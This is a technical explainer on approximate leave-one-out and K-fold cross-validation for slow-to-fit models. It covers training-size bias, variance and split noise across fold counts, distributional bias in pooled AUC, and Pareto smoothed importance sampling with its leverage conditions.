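# Approximate leave-one-out and K-fold cross-validation for models that are slow to fit

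## What does cross-validation estimate, and why is exact leave-one-out so expensive?

Cross-validation is a family of methods for estimating how well a statistical model predicts data not used to fit it. The analyst fits the model to some of the observations, predicts the rest, and compares the predictions with the observed values. Repeating this with different observations left out each time uses the whole data set. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* distinguishes between using cross-validation to estimate the prediction error of a model already chosen and using it to choose among several candidates.

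A model usually predicts its training data, the observations used to fit it, better than it predicts new data, because fitting tunes the parameters to those observations, including their chance irregularities. Cross-validation estimates the average loss over new observations from the same population, where a loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Squared distance is a common loss for quantities, and for categories one can count errors. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that "the model" here means the complete procedure, including any choice of variables or rescaling of inputs that depends on the data. Each refit has to repeat those steps, or information about the held-out observations leaks into their own prediction.

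Hold-out validation requires the least computation. It sets aside one fixed part of the data, fits the model once to the rest, and scores the fit on the part set aside. K-fold cross-validation splits the data into K parts, called folds, and fits the model K times, each time predicting one fold from the other K−1. Every observation gets exactly one prediction, from a fit that did not include it. The most common values of K in practice are five and ten, according to *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026). Leave-one-out (LOO) cross-validation uses the largest possible K, the number of observations n, so each fold holds a single observation.

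### The fit at hand and the average fit

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) showed in *Cross-validation* that cross-validation estimates the average error of a fitting method over many data sets of the same size better than it estimates the error of the one model fitted to the data at hand. Someone about to deploy that model wants to know its own error, which the cross-validation score may not estimate well.

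The proof covers linear regression by ordinary least squares, with normal noise of constant variance and squared-error loss. The model's error on new data depends only on the fitted coefficients, while the cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the observed and fitted values. Once the inputs are fixed, the residuals are statistically independent of the coefficients, so the score contains no information about whether this particular data set produced unusually good or bad coefficients. In a simulation with 100 observations and 20 input variables, the score was closer to the average error over data sets with the same inputs than to the error of the fit at hand.

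We shouldn't expect such clean independence for every model. But *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) seems right in its broader description of cross-validation as evaluating a modelling strategy by averaging over several fits, none of which is the final one.

### Posteriors, draws and the log score

Much of the work on cross-validation for slow models concerns Bayesian models. A Bayesian model has a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values of the parameters θ are plausible before seeing the data. It also has a likelihood, p(y | θ), the probability of the data y given θ. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data. Predictions average over the posterior, so they include the uncertainty about θ.

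Such a model predicts a full probability distribution, so it makes sense to score the whole distribution. The log score is the logarithm of the probability (or, for continuous outcomes, the probability density) that the model assigned to the outcome that occurred. Higher scores are better, and the score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster maximises the expected score only by stating the true distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat means that the model gave the outcome about 2.7 times as much probability or density.

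Log scores are hard to interpret at first. In one case from the statistician Aki Vehtari's list of answers for practitioners, a user modelling an outcome with 22 categories got scores of around −461 per observation. Guessing uniformly among the categories scores log(1/22), or about −3.1, so the code had to be wrong. The corrected version scored about −2.3, a little better than guessing. Densities are harder to judge than probabilities because they can exceed 1 and depend on the units. Recording lengths in metres instead of centimetres adds log(100), about 4.6 nats, to every observation's score without improving the model.

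Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2016), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, define the expected log predictive density, or elpd, as the total log score that the fitted model would earn on average on n new observations:

$$\text{elpd}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{E}_{\tilde y_i\sim p_t}\big[\log p(\tilde y_i\mid y)\big].$$

Here E stands for an average over the distribution written beneath it, and p_t is the true distribution of new data, which nobody knows. LOO replaces the unknown new observations with the ones already in hand, and predicts each from all the others:

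$$\widehat{\text{elpd}}_{\text{LOO}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_{-i}),\qquad p(y_i\mid y_{-i})=\mathrm{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid y_{-i})}\big[p(y_i\mid\theta)\big].$$

Here y_−i is the data without observation i, and the expression on the right is the likelihood of y_i averaged over the posterior given y_−i. K-fold cross-validation instead uses the posterior given the data without the whole fold containing observation i. It still sums over single observations, so its total is on the same scale as the leave-one-out total.

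For most models, the average over the posterior has no closed form, so it is usually estimated from posterior draws. A draw is one complete set of parameter values picked at random from the posterior, so more plausible values turn up more often. Given S draws from the posterior without observation i, the estimate is the average of the S likelihood values for y_i. If four draws give y_i the probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.25, the average is 0.15 and the observation contributes log(0.15), about −1.9 nats. Real analyses use more draws, and Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian inference, saves 4,000 by default.

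Generating the draws is the slow part. The usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through the space of parameter values one step at a time and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step starts from the previous one, so the steps of a single chain must run in order. Successive draws also resemble each other, so 4,000 of them provide less information than 4,000 independent draws would. Each step re-evaluates the likelihood of the training data. The early part of each chain, before it has settled down, is discarded (by default, Stan runs four chains and discards the first 1,000 steps of each).

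### Hierarchical models

Many slow models are hierarchical. The data fall into groups, such as patients, schools or regions. Each group has parameters of its own, and those parameters in turn come from a distribution that all groups share. A standard small example, which Vehtari and colleagues also use, concerns a test-preparation programme in eight high schools. School i has an estimated effect y_i with a known standard error σ_i, and the model is

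$$y_i\sim N(\theta_i,\sigma_i^2),\qquad \theta_i\sim N(\mu,\tau^2).$$

Each school has its own true effect θ_i, but the mean μ and spread τ of these effects are shared across schools. One school had an estimated effect of 28 points with a standard error of 15, while most of the others were near zero or modestly positive. The model pulls this estimate towards the common mean, more strongly when τ is small. The estimate of θ_i therefore depends on the school's own data and, through μ and τ, on the data from all the other schools.

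With this structure, "new data" can mean a new measurement on a known patient or the first measurement on a new patient, which is much harder to predict. Leave-one-group-out cross-validation (LOGO) estimates performance on new patients by leaving out all of a patient's observations together. It needs one fit per group instead of one per observation. In *Bayesian cross-validation by parallel Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Cooper, Vehtari and colleagues (2023) simulated 50 groups of five observations each, for which LOGO takes 50 fits and LOO would take 250.

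### Counting the hours

Suppose that a model takes 30 minutes to fit to n = 1,000 observations and that the refits run one after another, each taking as long as the original fit.

| Method | Refits | Time for the refits | Observations in each refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact LOO | 1,000 | 500 hours | 999 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 5 hours | 900 |
| 5-fold | 5 | 2.5 hours | 800 |
| Hold-out of one fifth | 1 | 0.5 hours | 800 |
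| Approximate LOO | 0 | none | no refits |

Exact leave-one-out would take 500 hours, or just under three weeks, for one model. Comparing four models this way would take about 12 weeks, while 10-fold would take 20 hours for all four. The last row covers methods that start from the fit to all 1,000 observations, which the analyst needs anyway, and use it to estimate what each refit would have given. For Bayesian models, the main one is Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS), which reweights the draws from that fit. The reweighting takes negligible time compared with the fit.

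Some models take far longer than thirty minutes to fit. *Generalising rate heterogeneity across sites in statistical phylogenetics* (2017) reports that a single fit of models that reconstruct evolutionary trees from genetic sequences took between 2.5 and 16 days on a server of the time. Even at 2.5 days per fit, 10-fold cross-validation, normally the faster alternative to exact LOO, requires 25 days of computation. Exact LOO is feasible when n is tiny. In *Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for astrophysical model comparison using gravitational-wave background data* (2026), it took only five refits, although PSIS was still substantially faster.

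The refits are independent, so they can run in parallel. With a hundred machines, the 500 hours shrink to five. Cooper and colleagues ran the chains for all folds at once on graphics processors, reusing information from the full-data fit to shorten the start-up phase. In their experiments, the elapsed time could be about the same as for a single ordinary fit. This helps a good deal if the model suits such hardware, but all the chains still have to run. At four chains per fold, LOO for the 1,000-observation model would need 4,000. Someone also has to check that the chains have converged, which Cooper and colleagues count as a separate burden.

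### Where each method can go wrong

Vehtari's *Cross-validation FAQ* (2020) separates three choices that a name like "PSIS-LOO" combines: how to divide the data, which score to use, and how to compute the predictions for the left-out data. The distinction is useful because a problem with one choice often doesn't affect the others. The log score may be the wrong measure for a hospital that cares about missed diagnoses. LOO may be the wrong division if the next patient isn't already in the data. Or the reweighting may have failed, in which case a better computation would fix the estimate without changing the division or the score.

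It also shows that the two ways of avoiding 1,000 refits work differently. Ten-fold cross-validation changes how the data are divided and then fits the model as usual, while PSIS keeps the leave-one-out division and approximates the computation. Both save time, but they introduce different errors.

To see which, let Ĉ be the score that comes out of the computer, and C the score that an error-free computation on the same data and folds would give. Let E[C] be the average of C over all the data sets one might have had, and T the average performance of models fitted to all n observations. Then

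$$\hat C-T=(\hat C-C)+(C-\mathrm{E}[C])+(\mathrm{E}[C]-T).$$

The last bracket is the training-size bias. Each refit uses fewer observations than the final model, so it tends to predict a little worse, which makes the estimate pessimistic. With 1,000 observations, each LOO refit leaves out one and each 10-fold refit leaves out 100. A hold-out of half the data leaves out 500, which can matter a lot. Vehtari considers the bias usually negligible for LOO, and a concern for K-fold mainly when K is small or the model is complex for the amount of data.

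The middle bracket is the sampling error, which comes from having one particular data set. Every method has this error, and it is largest for hold-out, whose score uses only a fraction of the observations. K-fold adds some variation from the random assignment of observations to folds. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) calls this split noise, and LOO has none because there is only one way to leave out each observation in turn. The usual estimate of the sampling error is √n times the standard deviation of the n individual log scores. If that standard deviation is 1 nat in the running example, the standard error of the total is about 32 nats, and three weeks of computing would not reduce it. More data would reduce the error per observation but increase the error of the total, which grows with √n.

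The first bracket is the computation error, the main risk of any approximation that skips the refits. Stan's *loo glossary* describes the random part of this error, which comes from using a finite number of draws, as usually negligible compared with the sampling error. If so, a total error of half a nat hardly justifies spending 500 hours to correct it. Even so, when two models predict the same observations, much of the sampling error cancels in the difference between them, so a computation error of a few nats can decide the comparison. The computation error can also be a bias, which need not be small. Exact refits have computation error too. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, note that each refit also averages over a finite number of draws, so repeating the whole computation with a new random seed gives a different answer.

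## How does the number of folds change bias and variance?

Adding folds gives each refit more data, so the training-size bias shrinks for any model that improves with data. For a large class of models, leave-one-out achieves its low bias without the high variance that many people expect.

### Training-size bias

Some of a model's error is noise that no amount of data would remove. The rest, the reducible error, falls as the training set grows, often roughly in proportion to n^−α for some positive α. Each K-fold refit trains on n(K−1)/K observations, which inflates the reducible error by the factor

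$$\left(\frac{K-1}{K}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

With α = 0.5, the inflation is about 41% for two folds, 12% for five and 5% for ten. With α = 1, the usual rate for a regression with a fixed number of parameters, it is 25% for five folds and 11% for ten.

Those percentages apply only to the reducible part of the expected loss, so the total rises by a smaller percentage. Suppose a model predicts every new value with the mean of its m training values, and the loss is squared error. If the values have variance σ², a new value contributes σ² to the expected loss and the error in the training mean contributes σ²/m, for a total of σ²(1 + 1/m). With n = 100, the final model has an expected loss of 1.01σ². Five-fold cross-validation trains on 80 values, so its expected estimate is 1.0125σ². The reducible error is a quarter larger, but this adds a bias of only 0.0025σ². For normal data, the squared deviations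 have variance 2σ⁴, so the average of 100 of them has a standard deviation of about 0.14σ², more than fifty times the bias.

A similar calculation works for the log score. A well-behaved model with p parameters loses roughly p/(2m) nats per prediction from estimating them with m observations. In the running example of 1,000 observations, fitting to only 800 (five folds) or 900 (ten folds) makes the estimated total elpd too low by about 0.125p or 0.056p nats. With 20 parameters, the bias is 2.5 nats for five folds and 1.1 for ten, which hardly matters next to a standard error of 32. With 300 parameters the approximation is rough, but the bias would be around 37 nats for five folds and 17 for ten.

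These numbers fit the rule of thumb from Vehtari (2023), in *How big problem it is that cross-validation is biased?*, that more than ten folds are usually enough if the model has far fewer effective parameters than observations. The effective number of parameters measures how much freedom the model has once priors and shared distributions constrain it. Bias can also cancel when two models are compared on the same folds, but only if the smaller training sets worsen both models' predictions by about the same amount. In the example above, ten folds would bias a comparison between the 20-parameter and 300-parameter models by about 16 nats against the larger one.

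The smooth power law can also fail completely. In *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025) study a learner that has to recover d hidden numbers from exact linear equations modulo a prime q. Each observation supplies one equation. With fewer than d independent equations, the learner picks at random among the solutions that fit, and a wrong pick mispredicts a fraction 1 − 1/q of new inputs. Take d = 95, n = 100 and q = 101. The final model almost always recovers the hidden numbers, and so do the leave-one-out refits, which have 99 equations each. Ten-fold refits have only 90 each, so ten-fold cross-validation gives an error rate of about 99% even when the final model makes no errors. Few real problems have such a sharp threshold, but a small K is risky when a model has barely enough data.

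### Burman's correction

Prabir Burman proposed a correction in 1989 that needs no further refits. Write L(f) for the average loss of a fitted model f over all n observations, f̂ for the final model and f̂₋ₖ for the refit without fold k. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat C_{\text{corrected}}=\hat C+L(\hat f)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}L(\hat f_{-k}).$$

The final model fits the full data set better than the refits do, and the gap indicates how much leaving out observations increases the error. For the sample mean, the correction is exact on average. Each refit's loss over the full data set exceeds the final model's by the squared distance between their two means. With five folds and n = 100, that squared distance averages σ²(1/80 − 1/100) = 0.0025σ², which equals the bias.

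However, analysts seldom use this bias correction. According to Vehtari, it tends to increase the variance so much that it has no real benefit, even when it removes a noticeable bias. In the sample-mean example, removing the bias without increasing the variance would reduce the mean squared error of the five-fold estimate by only 0.03%.

### Do overlapping training sets raise the variance?

The usual argument is that leave-one-out has higher variance than K-fold with larger folds, because any two of its refits share nearly all their training data and so make nearly the same errors. Averaging strongly correlated numbers does little to reduce their variance. Refits that hold out larger folds share less training data, so their average should be more stable. Nachum and colleagues list this argument among the common heuristics for choosing K and note that it lacked a rigorous treatment.

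The argument leaves out pairs of observations in the same fold. Their predictions come from the same refit, so their training data overlap completely. Using fewer folds makes the refits differ more, but it also means that more pairs share a refit. Each observation shared between training sets also has more influence, because the training sets are smaller.

*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (November 2026) gives a formula for the covariance between two held-out losses, which can be added up over all pairs. For models that respond smoothly to their data, the part due to shared training data is proportional to the number of shared observations divided by m², where m is the number of training observations in each fit. With n = 100 and five folds, a pair in the same fold shares 80 training observations, which gives 80/80² = 0.0125. A pair in different folds shares 60, which gives 60/80²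 = 0.0094. The average over all pairs is 0.00997. Under leave-one-out, every pair shares 98 of 99 training observations, which gives 98/99² = 0.01000. So the extra overlap between refits under leave-one-out makes almost no difference to the total.

### The two roles of an observation

The paper's main result explains why the numbers agree. Each observation affects a cross-validation estimate both through its own loss when it is held out and through the refits it helps train. An outlier, for instance, is hard to predict and may also worsen the predictions for the other observations.

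Let vᵢ be observation i's share of all the held-out evaluations, and wᵢ its share of all the training. Both sets of shares sum to one. For a fixed set of splits with equal training sizes, the variance of the estimate is

$$\sigma_V^2\sum_i v_i^2+\sigma_T^2\sum_i w_i^2+2\gamma\sum_i v_iw_i+\text{interactions}.$$

The constant σ_V² measures how much observations differ in how hard they are to predict, averaged over possible training sets. σ_T² measures how much they differ in their effect on the expected performance of refits trained on them, multiplied by the training size. γ is the covariance between these two properties of an observation, and it can be negative. The interactions are effects that depend on two or more observations jointly.

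In K-fold cross-validation, every observation is held out once and trains K−1 refits, so vᵢ = wᵢ = 1/n. Each of the three sums then equals 1/n, and the leading part of the variance is (σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ)/n, which has no explicit dependence on K. The constants can still vary with K because they depend on the training size, but for most models they approach the same limits as the data grow. A model whose settings depend on the full sample size can be an exception. If an analyst sets a ridge penalty (a penalty that pulls regression coefficients towards zero) in proportion to n and keeps it for every refit, smaller training sets have a larger penalty per observation, and the leading variance changes with K.

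It matters that K-fold cross-validation tests every observation equally often. A common alternative draws a fresh random split each time, for example ten random splits into 90% training and 10% test data. Each observation is then in a test set once on average, but about 35% are never in one and others are in several. In a simulation with 100,000 data sets of 250 observations, using a simple kernel smoother and squared error, this scheme had 2.4 times the variance of ten-fold cross-validation, although both fit the model ten times on training sets of the same size.

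### Split noise and repeated K-fold

The interactions are where the number of folds makes a difference. They depend on which observations share a fold, and this is where K-fold's split noise comes from. For a given data-generating process, the variance of K-fold repeated R times with fresh random folds is exactly

$$\text{sampling variance}(m)+\frac{\text{split noise}(K)}{R}.$$

Here the sampling variance depends on the design only through the training size m. Leave-one-out has no split noise, so K-fold can have a lower variance only if the sampling variance increases with m by enough to outweigh K-fold's split noise.

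For the sample mean, the whole formula can be worked out by hand because no interaction involves more than two observations. With 100 normal values, it gives these results in units of σ²:

| Folds | Training size | Training-size bias | Total standard deviation | Standard deviation from fold assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.0100 | 0.151 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.0025 | 0.145 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.0011 | 0.144 | 0.009 |
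| 100 (LOO) | 99 | 0.0001 | 0.144 | 0 |

Leave-one-out is best on every measure, but the total standard deviation barely falls beyond five folds. With five folds, the random assignment of data to folds shifts the estimate about six times as much as the bias from training on less data does. Anyone comparing five-fold scores for different models should therefore use the same folds for all of them.

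The kernel smoother behaved similarly. With 250 observations, the variance of the estimated squared error was 16% higher for two folds than for leave-one-out, 2% higher for five and under 1% higher for ten. With 1,000 observations, it was 4% higher for two folds than for leave-one-out.

Repeating K-fold reduces the split noise but not the training-size bias or the sampling variance. With more repeats, the estimate converges to the average of K-fold over all possible fold assignments. The spread between repeats leaves out the sampling error, so it should not be used as a standard error. For learners like the sample mean, *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* shows that a fixed number of fits is better used in one run with as many folds as possible. For example, fifty fits allow either ten repeats of five-fold or a single run of 50-fold. In the sample-mean example, the standard deviations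 are almost identical, at 0.1440σ² and 0.1436σ² respectively, but the single run reduces the bias from 0.0025σ² to 0.0002σ².

One could also choose the partitions so that every pair of observations shares a fold equally often, which removes the part of the split noise that comes from pairs. That takes at least K(n−1)/(K−1) fits, which is more than the n fits leave-one-out needs.

### When leave-one-out does vary more

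The result in favour of leave-one-out assumes that the sampling variance doesn't increase with the training size. This is plausible for well-behaved models, but there are exceptions even among very simple ones. One example is a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome by averaging the training mean and a fixed guess of 0.75, with squared error as the loss. If the true probability is between 5/12 and 1/2, the variance of the estimate increases very slightly as the training sets grow. This only happens when the fixed guess is badly chosen.

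Leave-one-out can have high variance when a classifier ignores its inputs and predicts whichever label is more common in its training data. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips. The true error rate is 50% whatever the classifier learns, so cross-validation has no bias from training on fewer examples, and all of its error is variance. If 100 flips give 50 ones and 50 zeros, leaving out a one puts the zeros ahead by 50 to 49, so the classifier wrongly predicts zero. Leaving out a zero makes it predict one, which is also wrong. The leave-one-out estimate of the error rate is therefore 100%. An exact tie occurs in about 8% of data sets of this size.

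*Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* gives an exact formula for the covariance between folds in this case. For n = 100, it implies a standard deviation of 0.064 for two folds, 0.070 for five, 0.078 for ten and 0.150 for leave-one-out. Testing on 100 fresh observations would give 0.050. Even the training error, normally distrusted as too optimistic, is much more accurate than leave-one-out here, with a root-mean-square error of 0.050. The mean squared error of K-fold cross-validation grows like √K/n. For leave-one-out this is 1/√n, so four times as much data only halves it.

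This is consistent with the variance formula. Leave-one-out still has no split noise, but the sampling variance now rises steeply as the training sets grow from 50 to 99 observations. The interactions, normally negligible, are now the largest part of the variance.

### Worst cases and stability

The problem with the majority classifier extends to every method that picks, from at least two candidate classifiers, the one with the fewest training errors. Two of the candidates must disagree on some input. If every observation in the population has that input and a coin-flip label, the method has to predict the majority label in its training data. So for each such method, there is a population on which the mean squared error of K-fold cross-validation is at least of order √K/n. On this population, even the best choice, two folds, has about 1.64 times the mean squared error of an independent validation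 set of size n.

This minimax result concerns the worst population for a given method, with each prediction scored as right or wrong. There is nothing to learn in that population, and one vote can reverse every prediction. If a model outputs probabilities instead, removing one observation out of 100 changes a predicted probability from 0.50 to about 0.495, and the log score changes only slightly. The result is therefore a good reason to be careful with leave-one-out error counts for classifiers that are close to guessing, but a weak reason to avoid leave-one-out for log scores.

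The majority classifier also exposes a gap in older theory, much of which relies on stability. A learner is stable in this sense if removing some training data rarely changes its predictions. Removing a single observation changes the majority prediction with probability of order 1/√n, while removing one of K folds changes it with probability of order 1/√K. Cross-validation does best with few folds, even though the classifier is least stable there and bounds based on stability predict the worst performance. Leave-one-out does worse because the changes line up. In a tied data set, all 100 predictions flip the wrong way together.

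Nachum and colleagues separate these effects by splitting the mean squared error into parts. One part is the average squared gap between the true error of the final model and the mean true error of the refits. Another is the covariance between the estimates from different folds. The rest consists of noise from testing on finitely many observations and correction terms that are small if the true error varies little between training sets. The gap dominates in the linear-equation example, so more folds are better, while the covariance dominates for the majority classifier, so fewer are better.

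They also construct a classifier for which cross-validation has almost no advantage over testing on a single fold. It counts the ones in the training data and switches its prediction each time the count passes another multiple of √m, where m is now the size of a fold. The mean squared error of the cross-validation estimate is then of order K/n, the same as for a hold-out set of n/K observations. The classifier is not practical, but it rules out any general guarantee that averaging over folds helps by more than a constant factor.

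One-nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts the outcome of the closest training observation, is a more realistic difficult case. Each prediction depends on one training observation, so joint effects don't fade as the data grow. In simulations for *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, interactions made up about 40% of the five-fold variance at 250, 1,000 and 4,000 observations. Repetition is more useful for this learner. In a smaller simulation with 25 observations, the split noise of one five-fold partition is about 17% of the sampling variance, compared with under 4% for the sample mean. The theorem that ranks leave-one-out first doesn't cover this case.

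### Can a formula choose K?

McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, propose a rule for choosing the hold-out size under squared error. They add the expected reducible error at each hold-out size to the variance of its estimate, and choose the size with the smallest sum. For symmetric noise of constant variance σ², the variance term is 4σ²/h times the reducible error, where h is the number of held-out observations. For the sample mean with n = 100 and σ² = 1, the rule gives a hold-out size of about 16 observations, or six folds. With σ² = 4 the size is 27, or roughly four folds, and with σ² = 0.1 it is six, or about 17 folds.

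McAlinn and Takanashi partly intend the dependence on σ². Nobody knows the noise level exactly, so they want analysts to state the value they assume and see how the choice of K changes with it. But the rule adds a squared error to a variance of squared errors, and the two have different units. As a result, recording the same outcome in units half as large quadruples σ² and changes the recommended number of folds from six to four.

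The theory also describes a single hold-out set. For K-fold, McAlinn and Takanashi offer the same expression as a conservative bound, since an average over folds can't vary more than the most variable fold. The bound doesn't account for the main benefit of K-fold, which is that all n observations get scored whatever K is. Smaller folds make each fold's result noisier, but there are more folds to average. A hold-out set forces a trade-off between accurate training and accurate testing, which K-fold mostly avoids for well-behaved models.

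### Leave-one-out and pooled rankings

Leave-one-out has a different problem when the performance measure compares predictions with each other. The most common such measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen case, such as someone with the disease, gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5. A fold with one observation has no pair to compare, so analysts pool the leave-one-out predictions and compute a single AUC.

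Suppose a dataset has 30 cases and 70 controls, and a model predicts everyone's risk as the proportion of cases in its training data. The prediction is 29/99, or 0.293, when a case is left out and 30/99, or 0.303, when a control is left out. Every case therefore gets a lower predicted risk than every control, and the pooled AUC is 0. A model that reversed the sign of these predictions would have an AUC of 1, although neither model uses any predictors.

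Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, call this distributional bias. The mean of the training labels is always perfectly negatively correlated with the held-out label, so predictions pulled towards that mean are negatively correlated with the label too. They tested this on random labels with 20 random input variables, where a fair evaluation would give an average AUC of 0.5. Under leave-one-out, logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients got an average AUC of 0.23. Random forests and five-nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose predictions are less closely tied to the training mean, got 0.48.

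Their correction also removes from each training set a randomly chosen observation with the opposite label to the held-out one. In the example, every training set then lacks one case and one control, leaving 29 cases among 98 observations, so all predictions tie and the AUC is 0.5. On the random data, the average AUC of logistic regression also returned to 0.5.

Austin and colleagues then tested the correction on 49 public classification data sets, each cut down to 50 observations. The median AUC of penalised logistic regression rose from 0.74 under ordinary leave-one-out to 0.81 with the correction. Several data sets had an AUC of 0 before the correction, and none was below 0.4 after it. In four published biomedical analyses, the gains were smaller, between 0.005 and 0.021. Nobody knows the true AUC for these data sets, so the random-label simulations are better evidence that the correction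 makes the estimate more accurate as well as higher.

The bias can also change which model an analyst picks. Heavier penalties push predictions closer to the training mean, so the bias is largest for heavily penalised models. On random labels, the most heavily penalised models scored an AUC of 0, while the least penalised averaged 0.48. In data on complications of cancer immunotherapy, ordinary leave-one-out favoured penalty strengths between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻², but the corrected version favoured 10² to 10⁵.

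For numerical outcomes the correction is only partial, because there may be no observation whose removal restores the mean exactly. On pure noise, the median R² (the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains) was −0.016 under leave-one-out and −0.009 after correction. A fair value would be slightly negative, rather than the zero that Austin and colleagues treat as correct, because a model that has to estimate the mean from data predicts new values a little worse than the true mean would.

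The log score largely avoids this problem because it compares each prediction with its own outcome, not with predictions from other refits. In the example with 30 cases, the constant model has a total log score of −61.1 on its training data and −62.1 under leave-one-out. This drop of 1 nat is about the right penalty for estimating one parameter, so leave-one-out is correcting the optimism of the training score as intended.

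### AUC within folds

Computing an AUC inside each fold and averaging the results also avoids comparing predictions from different refits. This requires larger folds and uses only a fraction of the available pairs. The 30 cases and 70 controls form 2,100 pairs. With five folds of six cases and 14 controls each, only 420 pairs share a fold, and with ten folds only 210 do. The random assignment determines which pairs count, so this part of the split noise grows in proportion to K − 1. It is also larger when one class is rare.

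For AUC, an intermediate number of folds can have the lowest variance. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* reports that, in simulations with 250 observations, split noise fell by about 70% from two folds to five, then rose by almost half from five to ten. Total variance was lowest at five folds, but only about 1% lower than at ten.

Paired K-fold removes the noise from missing pairs. It divides the cases into K parts and the controls into K parts, and fits the model once for every combination, leaving out one part of each. Every case is then compared with every control exactly once, using a model fitted without either. This requires K² fits, which is 25 for five folds and 100 for ten. Its limit, leave-pair-out, would need 2,100 fits here, or about six weeks at half an hour each.

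For a slow model, exact stratification takes less computation. Ten folds with three cases and seven controls each keep the proportion of cases in the training data at 30% in every refit. Austin and colleagues found that this stratification removed the distributional bias from pooled AUC in their random-label simulations. Pooled AUC uses all 2,100 case-control pairs and needs only ten fits, although the ranking can still be distorted if some refits give generally higher predictions than others for other reasons.

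## How does PSIS get leave-one-out from a single fit?

Each leave-one-out posterior differs from the full posterior by a single factor, the likelihood of the left-out observation. The PSIS weights cancel that factor, so the draws from one fit can replace all n refits.

### From one posterior to n

The derivation assumes that the observations are independent once the parameters are given. The posterior is then proportional to the prior times one likelihood term per observation, and removing observation i means dividing by its term:

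$$p(\theta\mid y_{-i})\;\propto\;\frac{p(\theta\mid y)}{p(y_i\mid\theta)}.$$

Importance sampling estimates averages over one distribution using draws from another. Each draw gets a weight proportional to the ratio of the two densities at that point. Here the weight of draw s is

$$r_s=\frac{1}{p(y_i\mid\theta_s)}.$$

Parameter values that make y_i unlikely get more weight, because including y_i in the fit made those values rarer than they would be without it. The estimate of the held-out density is the weighted average of the likelihood values. Each weight cancels its own likelihood in the numerator, which leaves

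$$\hat p(y_i\mid y_{-i})=\frac{\sum_s r_s\,p(y_i\mid\theta_s)}{\sum_s r_s}=\frac{S}{\sum_s 1/p(y_i\mid\theta_s)}.$$

This estimate, which Gelfand, Dey and Chang proposed in 1992, is the harmonic mean of the S likelihood values. Computing it requires only the log-likelihood of every observation under every draw from the original fit. Vehtari and colleagues note that users who write their own Stan programs have to code those terms explicitly.

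### How one draw can dominate

Suppose that five draws from the full posterior give y_i the likelihoods 0.20, 0.25, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.10. The weights are 5, 4, 5, 4 and 10, so the estimate is 5/28, or 0.179, and the log score is −1.72. If the last likelihood were 0.001 instead, its weight would be 1,000 out of a total of 1,018, the estimate would drop to 0.005, and the log score would fall to −5.32. The ordinary average of the five likelihoods would hardly change, from 0.20 to 0.18.

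With thousands of draws, the trouble comes from likelihood values so rare that a run may miss them. Suppose half the draws give a likelihood of 0.20 and half 0.25, except that one draw in 20,000 gives 0.00001. The ordinary draws contribute 4.5 to the average weight and the rare ones contribute 100,000/20,000 = 5, so the correct log score is log(1/9.5), or −2.25. No run of 4,000 draws gets close to that score. About 82% of such runs contain no rare draw, so they give −1.50 and show no sign of a problem. Most of the rest contain exactly one and give −3.38.

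### Leverage and infinite variance

The average weight under the full posterior is 1/p(y_i | y_−i), which is finite whenever the model gives y_i a positive density. The variance of the weights also depends on the average squared weight, which is proportional to

$$\int \frac{p(\theta)\prod_{j\neq i}p(y_j\mid\theta)}{p(y_i\mid\theta)}\,d\theta .$$

This amounts to removing observation i twice. If the prior and the other observations only weakly constrain the parameters that y_i helps to determine, the integral diverges. The harmonic mean still converges to the right value as S grows, but its error may shrink more slowly than the usual rate of 1/√S.

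In a linear model with normal noise of known variance σ², and a flat or normal prior on the coefficients, the condition is simple. The leverage h_i of an observation is the posterior variance of its fitted value divided by σ². It is also the amount by which the fitted value moves when y_i moves by one unit. Measure everything in units of σ, and let e be the residual of y_i from the posterior mean. In a given draw, the fitted value deviates from its posterior mean by some amount z, which has a normal distribution with variance h_i. The log weight of the draw is then

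$$\log r=\text{constant}+\tfrac12(e-z)^2 .$$

For large z, the a-th power of the weight grows like exp(az²/2), while the density of z shrinks like exp(−z²/2h_i). The average of the a-th power is therefore finite only if a < 1/h_i. A distribution with a power-law upper tail of tail index k has finite moments only below order 1/k, so the tail index of these weights equals the leverage h_i. Setting a = 2 shows that the weights have finite variance only if h_i < 0.5. *Robust leave-one-out cross-validation for high-dimensional Bayesian models* (Silva and Zanella, 2022) proves this condition for any number of coefficients, even when there are more coefficients than observations.

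In a model that only estimates a mean under a flat prior, every observation has leverage 1/n, so the variance is finite for any n above two. In a regression with p coefficients and a flat prior, the leverages sum to p. A model with 20 coefficients and 1,000 observations has an average leverage of 0.02, which is harmless unless a few observations have very unusual inputs. Once p reaches n/2, the variance must be infinite for at least one observation.

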